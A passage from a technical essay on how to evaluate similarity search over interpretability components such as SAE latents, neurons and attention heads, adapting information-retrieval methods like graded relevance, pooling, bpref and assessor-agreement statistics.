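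| Relation | Example in GPT-2 Small | A search that should return it |
|---|---|---|
| Same trigger | Name mover and negative name mover | Everything that responds to a concept |
| Same effect on the output | Two name movers | Components to steer together |
| Same role in a circuit | Duplicate-token head and induction head | Alternative routes to the same result |
| Backup | Name mover and backup name mover | Everything to ablate to stop a behaviour |
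| Opposite effect | Name mover and negative name mover | Reasons why an ablation raises the right answer's logit |
| One feeds the other | S-inhibition head and name mover | The path from input to output |

In a search for duplicates, a result is relevant only if it has both the same trigger and the same effect as the query. Dreyer and colleagues calculate the redundancy of a set of neurons as the average similarity between each neuron and its nearest neighbour in the set, using the inputs that activate them. Neurons that are semantically redundant by this measure need not be functionally redundant, as their zebra and boarfish example showed. In one of their image classifiers, a search for "person" returned a neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin, and the classifier also used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums. Both neurons are correct results for someone checking whether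 the classifier responds to people's appearance, but merging them as duplicates would probably damage the classifier.

The backup relation is probably the easiest to miss. Ablating a backup head on its own changes little, so there is almost no effect to compare when measuring causal similarity. For a search to find backups, the evaluator has to ablate the main component before measuring the candidates.

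### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

Trigger and effect would not need separate treatment if we could predict one from the other. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested this indirectly in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* by describing the same SAE latents and neurons from different evidence. One description used the text that activated the component most. Another, vocabulary projection, used the tokens that the component's direction promotes when projected directly onto the vocabulary. A third, token change, used the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers amplified the component on 32 random passages.

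Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. The description passed if the component's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, they amplified the component while the model under study wrote text, and did the same for two random components. A language model then chose which of the three sets of text fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

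| Evidence behind the description | Residual-stream latents, Gemma-2-2B: input / output test | Neurons, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct: input / output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.6% / 49.2% | 85.6% / 36.9% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% / 56.5% | 71.2% / 45.8% |
| Token change | 44.7% / 54.9% | 74.0% / 43.8% |
| All three | 66.6% / 64.9% | 86.2% / 41.8% |

The gap is clearest for neurons, where descriptions from activating text predicted what would activate a neuron 86% of the time but were barely better than chance at predicting its effect. The pattern does not hold for SAE latents in Llama-3.1-8B, where descriptions from activating text beat vocabulary projection on the output test too, by 71.8% to 64.2%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the output test as fairly noisy.

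One of their latents fires on passages about bidding and competition and promotes tokens that are variants of "war". Together, the passages and tokens suggest that the latent helps the model write phrases like "bidding war" and "culture war", though neither explains it alone.

To find out how common this is, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents in Gemma-2-2B. The descriptions matched for 41% of them. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For another 23%, the two covered different aspects that made sense together, as with "bidding war", and for 13% they had no clear connection. The comparison included only descriptions that passed both tests, so the shares could be quite different for latents that are hard to describe. Even among these relatively clear latents, an assessor with only one kind of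 evidence would have missed a different aspect in about a third of cases.

### A criterion with two grades

Search engine evaluators often use more than two grades of relevance. Passages in TREC Deep Learning 2019, a widely used test collection, are graded as perfectly relevant, highly relevant, related or non-relevant, as Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. A similar scale can work for components if assessors grade each pair twice, once for the trigger and once for the effect. For an attention head, the trigger is what the head attends to and when.

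| Grade | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | If someone mixed the two components' inputs together, the assessor could not sort them again | Both change the same outputs by similar relative amounts |
| 2 | Clearly the same kind of input, but the assessor could sort most of them; one trigger may be part of the other | Clearly the same kind of output, with visible differences; one may affect only some of what the other affects |
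| 1 | Only a broad theme or grammatical category in common | Only a broad theme in common |
| 0 | No more in common than a random pair | No more in common than a random pair |

The table needs a few more rules. If one component raises the outputs that the other lowers, the assessor grades how well the outputs match and adds the word "opposite". For a name mover and a negative name mover, a grade of 0 would hide their relation, and a 3 without the word "opposite" would mark them as duplicates. Assessors also need a "cannot tell" option, because some latents have no visible pattern and a 0 would wrongly record them as unrelated. The criterion should state the purpose of the search and the kind of text it covers, since leaving out such background is known to affect how much assessors agree.

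Backup and feeding relations do not fit on this scale, because comparing two dashboards can't show that one component starts working when the other stops. The evaluator can record these relations as separate yes-or-no labels wherever an ablation experiment has tested them.

The first pair to grade is name mover 9.9 and negative name mover 10.7. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, both attend to the same names, so the trigger grade is 3. McDougall and colleagues sampled completions of ordinary text from the 5% where head 10.7 mattered most, and in 80% of them the head suppressed an already predicted word. These words included "Adobe", "Beijing" and "cocaine" as well as names. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which works out what heads do from their weights, also finds that the name movers and negative name movers carry out many operations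 besides copying or suppressing names. A trigger grade of 2 therefore seems right for a collection built on general text. The effect grade is 3 (opposite), which the weights also support, since the same paper classifies the negative heads as the suppressing version of name copying.

The second pair is the "bidding war" latent and a hypothetical latent that fires on accounts of battles and also promotes "war". Their triggers have only conflict in common, so the trigger grade is 1, but the effect grade is 3. The third pair is Dreyer and colleagues' example of neurons for zebra stripes and boarfish stripes. The image patches look alike but an assessor could tell them apart, so the trigger grade is 2. In a classifier that must distinguish the two animals, the neurons should support different answers, so the effect grade is 0.

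An evaluator can reduce the two grades to one, depending on the purpose of the search. For finding duplicates, the lower grade counts, and "opposite" is scored as 0. For steering, only the effect grade counts, and "opposite" is again scored as 0. For finding everything that responds to a concept, only the trigger grade counts.

| Pair | Trigger | Effect | Duplicates | Steering | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
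| Name mover 9.9, negative name mover 10.7 (general text) | 2 | 3, opposite | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "Bidding war" latent, battle latent | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Zebra-stripe neuron, boarfish-stripe neuron | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

No single grade would be right for all three of the right-hand columns. Keeping the two grades separate takes assessors extra time, but it lets the same judgments be used for several purposes. Someone searching for counterexamples could instead look for candidates with a trigger grade of 1 or 2, since a candidate with a 3 fires on the same text as the query component.

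Using vocabulary projection as evidence for the effect grade favours decoder cosine, as do the lists of promoted tokens discussed earlier. Token change is somewhat better because the amplified latent passes through the rest of the model, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed that the two methods often produce similar descriptions. A more independent check would be to show assessors how ablating the component changes the output on text where it normally fires, though this would favour causal similarity.

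### Choosing the query components

In *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment*, Soboroff (2010) notes that the choice of queries determines what a collection can measure. The queries for some early document collections turned out to have predicted the result of the evaluation. The equivalent mistake in component search is to choose query components because they are easy to understand.

Suppose 30% of the latents in an SAE have a clear function, and a tool returns eight related candidates in the top ten for these but three for the rest. The average over all latents is $0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 3 = 4.5$, while a demonstration with hand-picked clear latents would give 8. Assessors may also recognise the neighbours of clear latents more easily, which would inflate the difference further.

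Random sampling within groups, or strata, avoids this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues drew 40 latents at random from each layer of every SAE, which gave them 4,160 for Gemma-2-2B. Human assessors can't grade neighbours for that many latents, but they could do so for 50. An evaluator could divide the 26 layers into five groups and the latents in each group into five bands by how often they fire, then draw two latents from each of the 25 combinations. The bands might be below 0.01% of tokens, 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10% and above 10%. Latent 1661, the "similar" latent, would be in the third band.

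The evidence for relevance varies with layer and component type. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study, descriptions from vocabulary projection did worse on the output test in early layers and improved gradually in later ones. Even the best descriptions of SAE latents from MLP layers reached only about 50% on the output test, compared with about 67% for residual-stream latents in the same model. Neurons and heads should probably have separate query sets, because their ranking formulas also differ. A set of fifty heads would include more than a third of all the heads in GPT-2 Small.

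Sampling equal numbers of queries from each band lets the evaluator see where a measure fails, but it distorts the overall average. If only 2% of latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, that band supplies ten times its share of the queries. To estimate how well a tool works for a randomly chosen latent, the evaluator has to weight each band's score by its true share of latents.

Dead latents, which never fire on the sampled text, made up as much as 29% of some of the Gemma-2 SAEs that Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined. Activation similarity is undefined for them because the formula divides by zero, but decoder cosine still returns a list. Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the text. With prompts built from the tokens that the latents promote or suppress, the researchers activated 62% of the dead residual-stream latents they tried and 9% of those from MLP layers. Most of these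 fired on a prompt containing only the start-of-text marker and one other token, which is weak evidence that they do anything in normal use. It is reasonable to leave dead latents out of the main set of queries and report how many there were, but to keep them as candidates, since a tool can return them.

Very dense latents cause almost the reverse problem. Suppose two latents fire with constant strength on fractions $p_i$ and $p_j$ of tokens, independently of each other. Their uncentred co-activation is then

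$$\rho = \frac{p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i\,p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i\,p_j}.$$

Two unrelated latents that each fire on 40% of tokens score 0.4, while two that each fire on 0.1% score 0.001. Other dense latents can therefore fill the top of the list for a dense query latent, even if they are unrelated to it. Dense latents should stay in a separate band, because leaving them out would hide this weakness.

The organisers of TREC, an annual series of evaluation workshops that began in 1992, also try to balance their queries. According to Soboroff, they drop queries that seem likely to have too many relevant documents and avoid any that look trivial or intractable. They limit near-repeats too. When several medical queries for one web task all led to the same few sites, they kept at most one. The same rule applies to components, because if all eleven San Francisco latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest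 SAE were queries, a measure that found this family would get credit eleven times.

Dropping intractable queries is harder to justify for components. People use similarity search partly because they don't understand a component, so obscure latents are normal queries. It is better to keep them, let assessors answer "cannot tell", and report how often they do.

### Building the pool

Cleverdon's original collections had a relevance judgment for every pair of document and query. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed pooling in 1975 for collections too large to judge completely. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes the usual form, in which researchers take the union of the top $k$ documents from a variety of retrieval methods, judge those, and assume that everything else is irrelevant.

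For components, the evaluator first fixes the model, the SAE and the text sample, and has every similarity measure rank all candidates for every query. The four measures might be decoder cosine, encoder cosine, uncentred co-activation and causal similarity. The evaluator takes the ten highest candidates from each list, which gives at most

$$50\ \text{queries} \times 4\ \text{measures} \times 10\ \text{candidates} = 2{,}000\ \text{pairs}.$$

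Next, the evaluator merges the four lists for each query and removes repeats. This leaves 500 pairs if all four measures returned the same candidates, or 1,300 if they returned an average of 26 different candidates per query. The evaluator then shuffles the candidates and hides which measure supplied them and at what rank, so that assessors can't favour a measure or assume that the first candidate is the best.

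Parry and colleagues gave each of their eight assessors about 1,125 pairs of queries and short passages to grade. Comparing two dashboards takes longer than reading a passage, but a small group could still grade 2,000 pairs.

Forty candidates out of 16,383 is about 0.24% of the SAE. TREC pools cover a similar proportion of their collection. *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) puts the typical pool at 1,000 to 2,000 documents per query out of roughly 800,000. But those pools drew on several dozen rankings, so each relevant document had many more chances to be included.

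The similarity measures used to build the pool should differ from one another as much as possible. Soboroff points out that rankings from one research group are often variations of the same system, and recommends taking more documents from fewer rankings. Pearson correlation and uncentred co-activation nearly agree for latents that fire rarely, so adding the first to a pool that already has the second would add few new latents. Increasing the pool depth from 10 to 15 would probably be a better use of the same effort. People can also search by hand. In the Japanese evaluation NTCIR-1, manual searches found 17% of the relevant documents that only one source had contributed. An interpretability researcher could look for related latents through text explanations or known circuits.

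Pooling to depth 10 is enough to calculate exactly how many of each measure's top ten are related, but not to count all the related components in the model, because a broad latent may have split into far more than ten. One check is to judge ranks 11 to 20 for a few queries. If these candidates are nearly as good as the first ten, the pool is too shallow. TREC organisers ran a similar check on two early collections by judging a second hundred documents from each ranking. They found about one new relevant document per ranking on average, with large differences between queries.

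Some pooling methods find more relevant candidates with the same number of judgments. In move-to-front pooling, the assessor keeps judging candidates from the ranking that most recently produced a relevant one, and a ranking loses priority when it produces an irrelevant one. Buckley and colleagues calculated that, with as many judgments as a depth-50 pool needs, this method would find 79% of the relevant documents in the official pool while judging only 48% of the irrelevant ones. *Fixed-Cost Pooling Strategies* (2021) compares 22 strategies on nine TREC collections and finds that the choice significantly affects the cost of building an unbiased collection. With only 2,000 pairs, plain pooling to a fixed depth is probably still preferable, because it judges every measure's results to the same depth. A strategy that favors rankings with early relevant results may leave a measure's more unusual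 results unjudged.

The pool should also contain some pairs that no measure chose. Four random candidates per query add 200 pairs, and their grades show how often unrelated components look related to an assessor. If random pairs often get a 1, then a measure whose results mostly get a 1 has found very little. Random pairs are much less useful for checking whether the pool is complete. Even if none of the 200 were related, the true rate of related pairs could be as high as about 1.5%, or roughly 245 missed candidates per query.

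A planted duplicate is the query component itself, shown under a different number and with a different sample of the inputs on which it fires. It should get a 3 for both trigger and effect. If it often doesn't, either the assessor is not paying attention or the dashboards contain too few examples to show what a component does.

Hard negatives are candidates that resemble the query component in one respect but probably differ in another, such as a latent with a similar explanation but different promoted tokens. Some may turn out to be related to the query, so assessors should grade them without being told which candidates are hard negatives. It would not be safe to assume that most are irrelevant, as developers who train search engines often do when they use high-ranking documents as hard negatives. Adding 50 planted duplicates and 100 hard negatives brings the maximum to 2,350 pairs. The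 evaluator excludes these additions from a measure's score unless that measure also returned the candidate in its own top ten.

### Candidates outside the pool

Every pool misses some relevant items. Zobel (1998) found that comparisons between systems in the TREC collections appeared reliable, but that many relevant documents were probably missing from the pools, so estimates of the share of relevant documents a system had found were too high. NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, adds in a summary that the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems but very unevenly across queries.

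The comparison becomes unfair when the missing items are mostly the ones that a particular measure would find. Slides from CLEF, a European evaluation forum, define a collection as fair if it has no bias against the systems that helped build it, and reusable if it is also fair to other systems. A pool built from four similarity measures should be fair to those four, but it may not be fair to a fifth.

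In a collection of about a million news articles, Buckley and colleagues found that documents containing the words of the query's title filled much of the pool and crowded out relevant documents without those words. Fifty rankings had each contributed their top 55 documents per query. One system had instead built its queries from relevant documents in an older collection. Of the 2,750 documents it contributed to the pool, about 405 were relevant documents that no other system had found. Without its own contributions, its score would have fallen by about a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202.

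Something similar could easily happen with components. If most of the measures compare decoder directions, the pool will fill with latents whose directions are close to the query's. A new causal measure might return latents that have the same effect as the query but different directions, and most of these would not have been judged. Counting them as unrelated would penalize the new measure for finding related latents that the other measures missed.

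The leave-one-measure-out check estimates the size of this bias. For each measure, the evaluator removes the related candidates that only that measure contributed and recalculates its score. Suppose causal similarity returns six related candidates in its top ten, three of which no other measure found. Removing those three lowers its score from 0.6 to 0.3. A new measure that is equally different from the others could therefore lose half its score.

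Zobel's version of this test showed average losses of 0.5% and 2.2% in two TREC collections. Losses for component search will probably be much larger, because each of the four measures contributes a quarter of the pool. An Arabic collection from 2001, which had only ten participating groups, may be a closer comparison. Soboroff reports that 9 of 28 rankings lost more than 10%. The organisers suspected the main causes were the small number of groups and the variety of their methods.

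Closely related measures have to be removed together. If encoder and decoder cosine return mostly the same latents, removing the contributions of only one will change little. For the same reason, a small loss is reassuring only when the measures are different. A pool built from four versions of decoder cosine would pass the check easily and still miss everything that decoder cosine can't find.

When a new measure returns candidates without judgments, the simplest option is to count them as unrelated. Buckley and colleagues point out that this can only lower the new measure's score, so a win is still valid. A loss means little if half of the top ten candidates are unjudged, so an evaluator should always report the unjudged share.

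Another option is bpref, which Buckley and Voorhees designed to ignore unjudged items. It lowers the score for each judged irrelevant item that ranks above a relevant one. For example, the ranking "unjudged, relevant, unjudged, irrelevant, relevant" gets the same score as "relevant, irrelevant, relevant". When Buckley and Voorhees discarded judgments at random, the order of systems under bpref barely changed until only about half of the judgments remained in their noisiest collection, and about a quarter in another.

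Those results may be too optimistic for a new similarity measure, because the gaps in a pool are not random. Buckley and Voorhees caution that a sufficiently novel system may retrieve documents for different reasons from the systems that contributed to the pool, and that bpref might not score it fairly. Bpref is also coarse for queries with only one or two relevant items, which may be common among latents, so Buckley and Voorhees used a modified version, bpref-10, in their experiments. Buckley also reports, in *bpref bug*, an error in the early code that may matter more when a ranking contains few judged items. Version 8.0 of the evaluation program corrects the error, so the version is worth checking before reusing old software.

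Inferred measures estimate the score that complete judgments would have given. *Estimating average precision with incomplete and imperfect judgments* shows that bpref diverges from average precision, a standard ranking score, as judgments become sparse, and proposes three estimates that stay closer to it. Such estimates work best when the judged items are a random sample with known probabilities. Buckley and colleagues cite work in which judging 10 to 20% of a traditional pool was enough. An evaluator who plans to use an inferred measure should therefore judge the top ten and also sample candidates from deeper ranks, such as 11 to 100.

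A program can also fill in the missing judgments. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, built an unbiased set of judgments from a biased one and got more accurate evaluations than with other methods, including bpref. For components this risks being circular, because to extend the judgments to new pairs the program needs some way to tell which components are alike, which is what the evaluation is supposed to test.

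Missing judgments are easier to collect for component search than for web search. A new similarity measure, pooled to depth 10 over 50 queries, adds at most 500 pairs, and fewer if it retrieves some that are already in the pool. Assessors can grade the new pairs under the same criterion, mixed with some pairs from the original pool to check that their standards have not changed.

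## Human assessors and how far they agree

Once the pool is ready, people have to grade the pairs in it. Two careful assessors will grade many pairs differently, so the evaluator needs to know how often they disagree and whether that could change which similarity measure scores best.

### The judging task

An assessor sees the query component next to one candidate and gives the pair a trigger grade and an effect grade. To grade the trigger, the assessor reads passages on which each component fires, with the active tokens highlighted. The passages should cover the whole range of activation strengths, because a component's strongest examples are usually its clearest, and showing only those would make it look more consistent than it is. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) divided each latent's activations into deciles by strength and used passages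 of 32 tokens. Two such passages per decile would give the assessor 20 for each component, or about two minutes' reading per candidate.

For grading the effect, the page shows the tokens that each component promotes and how the output changes when the evaluator ablates it. Showing both is safer because each kind of evidence favours a different measure. The assessor should enter the trigger grade before seeing this evidence. Otherwise, two latents that both promote "war" may seem to fire on similar text.

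*Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011) explains that TREC assessors do not know how many systems returned a document or how high they ranked it. The evaluator already hid each candidate's source and rank when building the pool, and should also hide its similarity score and probably any automatic explanation. An assessor who has just read the explanation "bidding and competition" will tend to find bidding in the passages, which would favour any similarity measure that compares explanations.

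Assessors also disagree with themselves. Scholer and colleagues searched eight years of TREC judgments for near-identical documents graded for the same query. Among pairs with at least one document judged relevant, the two grades differed in 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the collection. The inconsistent pairs tended to be further apart in the judging order. In TREC-6, an average of 133 other documents came between them, compared with 32 for the consistent pairs. It therefore makes sense for an assessor to grade all candidates for one query in one sitting. The evaluator can also repeat a few query-candidate pairs to check consistency, but an assessor who changes one grade in five is about as consistent as TREC's assessors.

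In the two collections with three grades, 82% and 72% of the inconsistencies were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant", so this distinction is a good subject for training. Assessors could grade 20 or 30 practice pairs from outside the collection and discuss where they disagreed before they start grading the collection itself.

After training, two assessors grade every pair independently. The pool described earlier has at most 2,350 pairs, so this takes up to 4,700 judgments. If eight assessors share the work and each judgment takes two minutes, each assessor would work for up to about 20 hours. A third assessor can then adjudicate by choosing a final grade where the first two are far apart. The evaluator should keep the original grades, since agreement can be measured only from independent judgments.

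In TREC, the main assessor for a query is the person who wrote it, who can say what they wanted to find. No procedure can give an assessor that authority over a latent, so neither assessor's grades are correct by default.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose assessors A and B have graded 200 pairs, and the evaluator counts a grade of 2 or 3 as "related".

| | B: related | B: unrelated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
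| A: related | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A: unrelated | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the two assessors agree, $(30 + 140)/200 = 0.85$. Overlap leaves out the pairs that both call unrelated. It is the number of pairs that both call related divided by the number that at least one calls related, $30/(30 + 20 + 10) = 0.50$.

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance:

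$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if A and B had each given out the same number of "related" grades at random. A called 25% of pairs related and B called 20% related, so

$$p_e = 0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.65, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57.$$

The three numbers differ mainly because most pairs are easy to reject. Someone who called every pair unrelated without looking would agree with A 75% of the time, but with an overlap and a kappa of 0. Kappa is higher than overlap here because it partly reflects the 140 pairs that both assessors rejected, which are excluded from overlap.

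This also makes kappa depend on which pairs are in the pool. If the evaluator added 800 random pairs and both assessors rejected all of them, raw agreement would rise to 0.97 and kappa to 0.65, although A and B would be no better at judging the difficult pairs. Overlap would stay at 0.50. The evaluator should therefore leave out random pairs and planted duplicates when calculating agreement.

A kappa estimated from 200 pairs is also fairly imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval for this example runs from about 0.44 to 0.71, and the real uncertainty is larger because pairs that share a query component are not independent.

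With four grades, ordinary kappa treats a 3 against a 2 as just as bad as a 3 against a 0. Weighted kappa charges more for larger differences:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of pairs to which A gave grade $i$ and B gave grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two assessors each use all four grades equally often, agree on 40% of pairs and differ by a single grade on the rest. Ordinary kappa is only 0.20, but weighted kappa is 0.76. Weighted kappa suits the 0–3 scale better, with separate figures for trigger and effect.

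Fleiss' kappa handles more than two assessors. For each item, it takes the share of assessor pairs that gave the same grade. If two of three assessors give a 3 and the other gives a 2, one of the three assessor pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. The average over all items is $\bar P$, and

$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar P - \sum_c p_c^2}{1 - \sum_c p_c^2},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of all grades that are $c$. Like Cohen's kappa, it ignores how far apart two grades are.

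### How far assessors agree about documents

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) is the best-known study of assessor disagreement. For each of 48 TREC-4 topics, the topic's author and two other assessors, from a group of 14, judged documents as relevant or not relevant. Webber's talk *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* (2012) gives the kappas for the three pairings of assessors as 0.45, 0.47 and 0.51, a little below the kappa in the 200-pair example.

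The other two assessors had overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 with the topic's author, but the sampling made these figures too high. They saw up to 200 documents that the author had accepted and up to 200 that the author had rejected. According to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), this covered 91% of the accepted documents but only 14% of the rejected ones, so it missed most of the documents that the author had rejected and someone else would have accepted. Correcting for this lowers the overlaps to 0.30 and 0.35. An evaluator who saves time by double-judging mostly related pairs would make the same error, unless the evaluator weights each pair to account for its chance of being sampled.

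Agreement varies a lot between groups of assessors. Webber cites work by Sormunen in which six master's students regraded 2,772 TREC documents over six months, with a trial set, corrections and regular meetings. Their kappa was 0.69. Roitblat and colleagues compared three teams of lawyers who reviewed documents for a legal case, and found kappas between 0.15 and 0.24.

Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment on the 43 queries of TREC Deep Learning 2019. Eight retrieval researchers took part, with two assigned to each query, and the original TREC judgments were the third set. The researchers judged every passage originally graded above 0, plus a sample of the others. They had the original descriptions of the four grades, but the queries were short questions with no explanation of what the person asking wanted to know.

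Agreement was lower than in TREC in the 1990s. With four grades, Cohen's kappa was 0.11 to 0.19 in the groups that included the original judgments, which is not far above chance. Reducing the scale to relevant or not relevant raised kappa to between 0.28 and 0.31. The two new assessors agreed somewhat better with each other, with a kappa of 0.34 to 0.47 on the reduced scale. Agreement with four grades was probably lower partly because ordinary kappa counts near misses as full disagreements. In a pilot, the assessors were unsure what separated a relevant passage from a highly relevant one. They gave the top grade to 12% of passages, compared with 1.5% in the original judgments.

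Parry and colleagues suspected that assessors were reading the same query differently, so they asked each assessor to write a narrative, a short account of who was searching and what would satisfy them. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other, who rejected almost everything, imagined a medical reader who needed only the connection between the two conditions. Fleiss' kappa for the query was 0.06.

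Parry and colleagues then chose three queries with low, middling and high agreement, fixed two narratives for each, and assigned each narrative to half of the assessors. From the low-agreement query to the middling one, kappa rose by 24% in one group and 46% in the other. From the middling query to the high-agreement one, it fell by 8% in one group and rose by 19% in the other. They conclude that fixed narratives reduce ambiguity, but the percentages support this only weakly because they compare different queries, not the same query with and without a narrative. Assessors with different narratives also sometimes agreed well, and Parry and colleagues think the main cause of disagreement is ambiguity in the query's wording.

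Longer instructions did not help in Webber's experiment either. Two final-year high school students judged emails for a simulated legal case, first with a one-sentence topic and then with five pages of guidelines written by an experienced lawyer. Their kappa barely changed, from 0.519 to 0.528. It rose to 0.95 or higher when they reviewed documents together, but this may have little to do with the documents themselves. On the first batch, one student's agreement with the official judgments improved from 0.45 to 0.68 while the other's stayed close to 0.7, and Webber suspects that the first student had adopted the second's view. The experiment covered only one topic and two assessors, so good guidelines may still help elsewhere. Still, the results from Sormunen's students suggest that time is better spent on practice and feedback than on a very long relevance criterion. The joint review is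 also a reason to give difficult pairs to a third assessor instead of asking the first two to talk until they agree.

### Judging latents without explanations

Two assessors can look at the same dashboard and form different ideas of what a query component does, even though the query has no wording to misread. The closest evidence on how well people handle this comes from Paulo and Belrose, who tested whether people can recognise a latent's pattern without describing it.

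In Paulo and Belrose's task, called intruder detection, the judge sees five short passages and tries to pick out the intruder, the only one that does not activate the latent. Active tokens are highlighted in the other four, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out. Random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose were the human judges themselves. They judged 105 latents from SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and usually saw 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent.

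Human assessors found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the four activating passages came from the strongest deciles. Their accuracy was above 80% for about a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. For most latents, people can see that the passages have something in common. The latents below 30% would probably produce many "cannot tell" answers in a similarity study.

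The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task. Across the latents, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy, although the humans mostly scored higher. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two human judges' accuracies correlated at 0.87 with each other, and the model's accuracy correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. Each latent in this set had only three to five trials, so a judge with four trials could score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

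These high correlations show that the judges found the same latents easy, which is not what kappa measures. Two assessors could agree perfectly on which latents are easy and still disagree about whether latent X is related to latent Y. The judges were also experts who had designed the task, and the passages gave no evidence about how the latents affect the output. Effect grades may therefore be harder to agree on than these results suggest.

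With a small change, the task could also be used for trigger grades. Under the relevance criterion, two components get a trigger grade of 3 only if an assessor could not tell their inputs apart. The evaluator can test this by showing four passages from the query component and one from the candidate as the intruder. If assessors find the intruder only about 20% of the time, the pair qualifies for a 3, provided that they find a random intruder much more often for the same query component. Without that check, two latents that assessors cannot make sense of would also get a 3.

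All five passages should come from the same decile, because mixing strong and weak passages could make one latent's passages look as if they came from different latents. When Paulo and Belrose took four passages from a latent's highest decile and one from its lowest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time.

### Whether disagreement changes the ranking

Assessors' disagreements matter less if they leave the order of the systems unchanged. The usual way to check is Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of systems that two rankings put in opposite orders. For $n$ systems and $D$ such pairs,

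$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Voorhees built many alternative sets of judgments by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic, then ranked the TREC-4 systems with each set. NIST's *Consistency* gives the mean tau between these rankings as 0.938. TREC-4 had 33 systems that searched the full collection, which makes 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.938 means that about 16 pairs changed order between two rankings on average. NIST reports similar results for other queries, scoring metrics and types of assessor.

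Parry and colleagues got a mean tau of 0.897 when they mixed the original and new judgments in the same way, and 0.879 when they compared the original ranking with rankings from the new assessors alone. They list Voorhees's result as 0.890, which would make the old and new collections equally stable. However, NIST's slides, Webber and *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* all give about 0.94. The 0.890 may come from another comparison in Voorhees's work, which also covered TREC-6.

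| | Voorhees | Parry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 48 | 43, with no descriptions |
| Grades | 2 | 4 |
| Cohen's kappa, two grades | 0.45–0.51 | 0.28–0.47 |
| Mean tau | 0.938 (NIST) or 0.890 (Parry and colleagues) | 0.879–0.897 |
| Pairs of systems that change order | 3% or 5.5% | 5–6% |

If NIST's figure is the right one to compare, the modern collection is somewhat less stable than the old one, but still stable enough for most purposes. Adjudication also seems to change rankings little. In another experiment with three judges, NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a mean tau of 0.956 between single-judge rankings and the adjudicated ranking, about the same as the 0.963 between pairs of single-judge rankings.

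A high average can hide large changes for particular systems. In Parry and colleagues' study, rankers that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of BM25, a classic word-matching method, fell significantly under the new judgments. Neural rankers that compare several passages at once also tended to fall. Many word-matching systems hardly moved, and RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of larger ones, often rose. In some pairs, a language-model ranker and another neural ranker often swapped order despite a large gap in their scores.

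Scores are less stable than rankings. Voorhees warns in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that a system's absolute score changes with the assessor and that only comparisons within one collection mean much. Parry and colleagues found that most systems had a lower nDCG@10 under the new judgments. This score is 1 when the top ten results are in the best possible order according to the judgments.

Parry and colleagues also used the new assessors' grades to estimate a human ceiling. They ranked the passages for each query by the assessors' average grade and scored this ranking against the original judgments, as they would a search engine's. It scored 0.81. The best automatic rankers score 0.78 to 0.80, and Parry and colleagues suggest that a system above 0.81 may be fitted to one group's opinions. For component search, the evaluator can rank each pool by B's grades and score that ranking against A's.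 If the result is 0.75, a similarity measure that scores 0.73 on that collection has almost no room to improve.

### Four measures and fifty queries

The reassuring results come from comparisons of dozens of systems, many of them far apart in quality. Four similarity measures make only six pairs, so tau drops from 1 to 0.67 if a single pair changes order. A tau of 0.9 from document retrieval is therefore weak evidence that the best two of four measures will keep their order.

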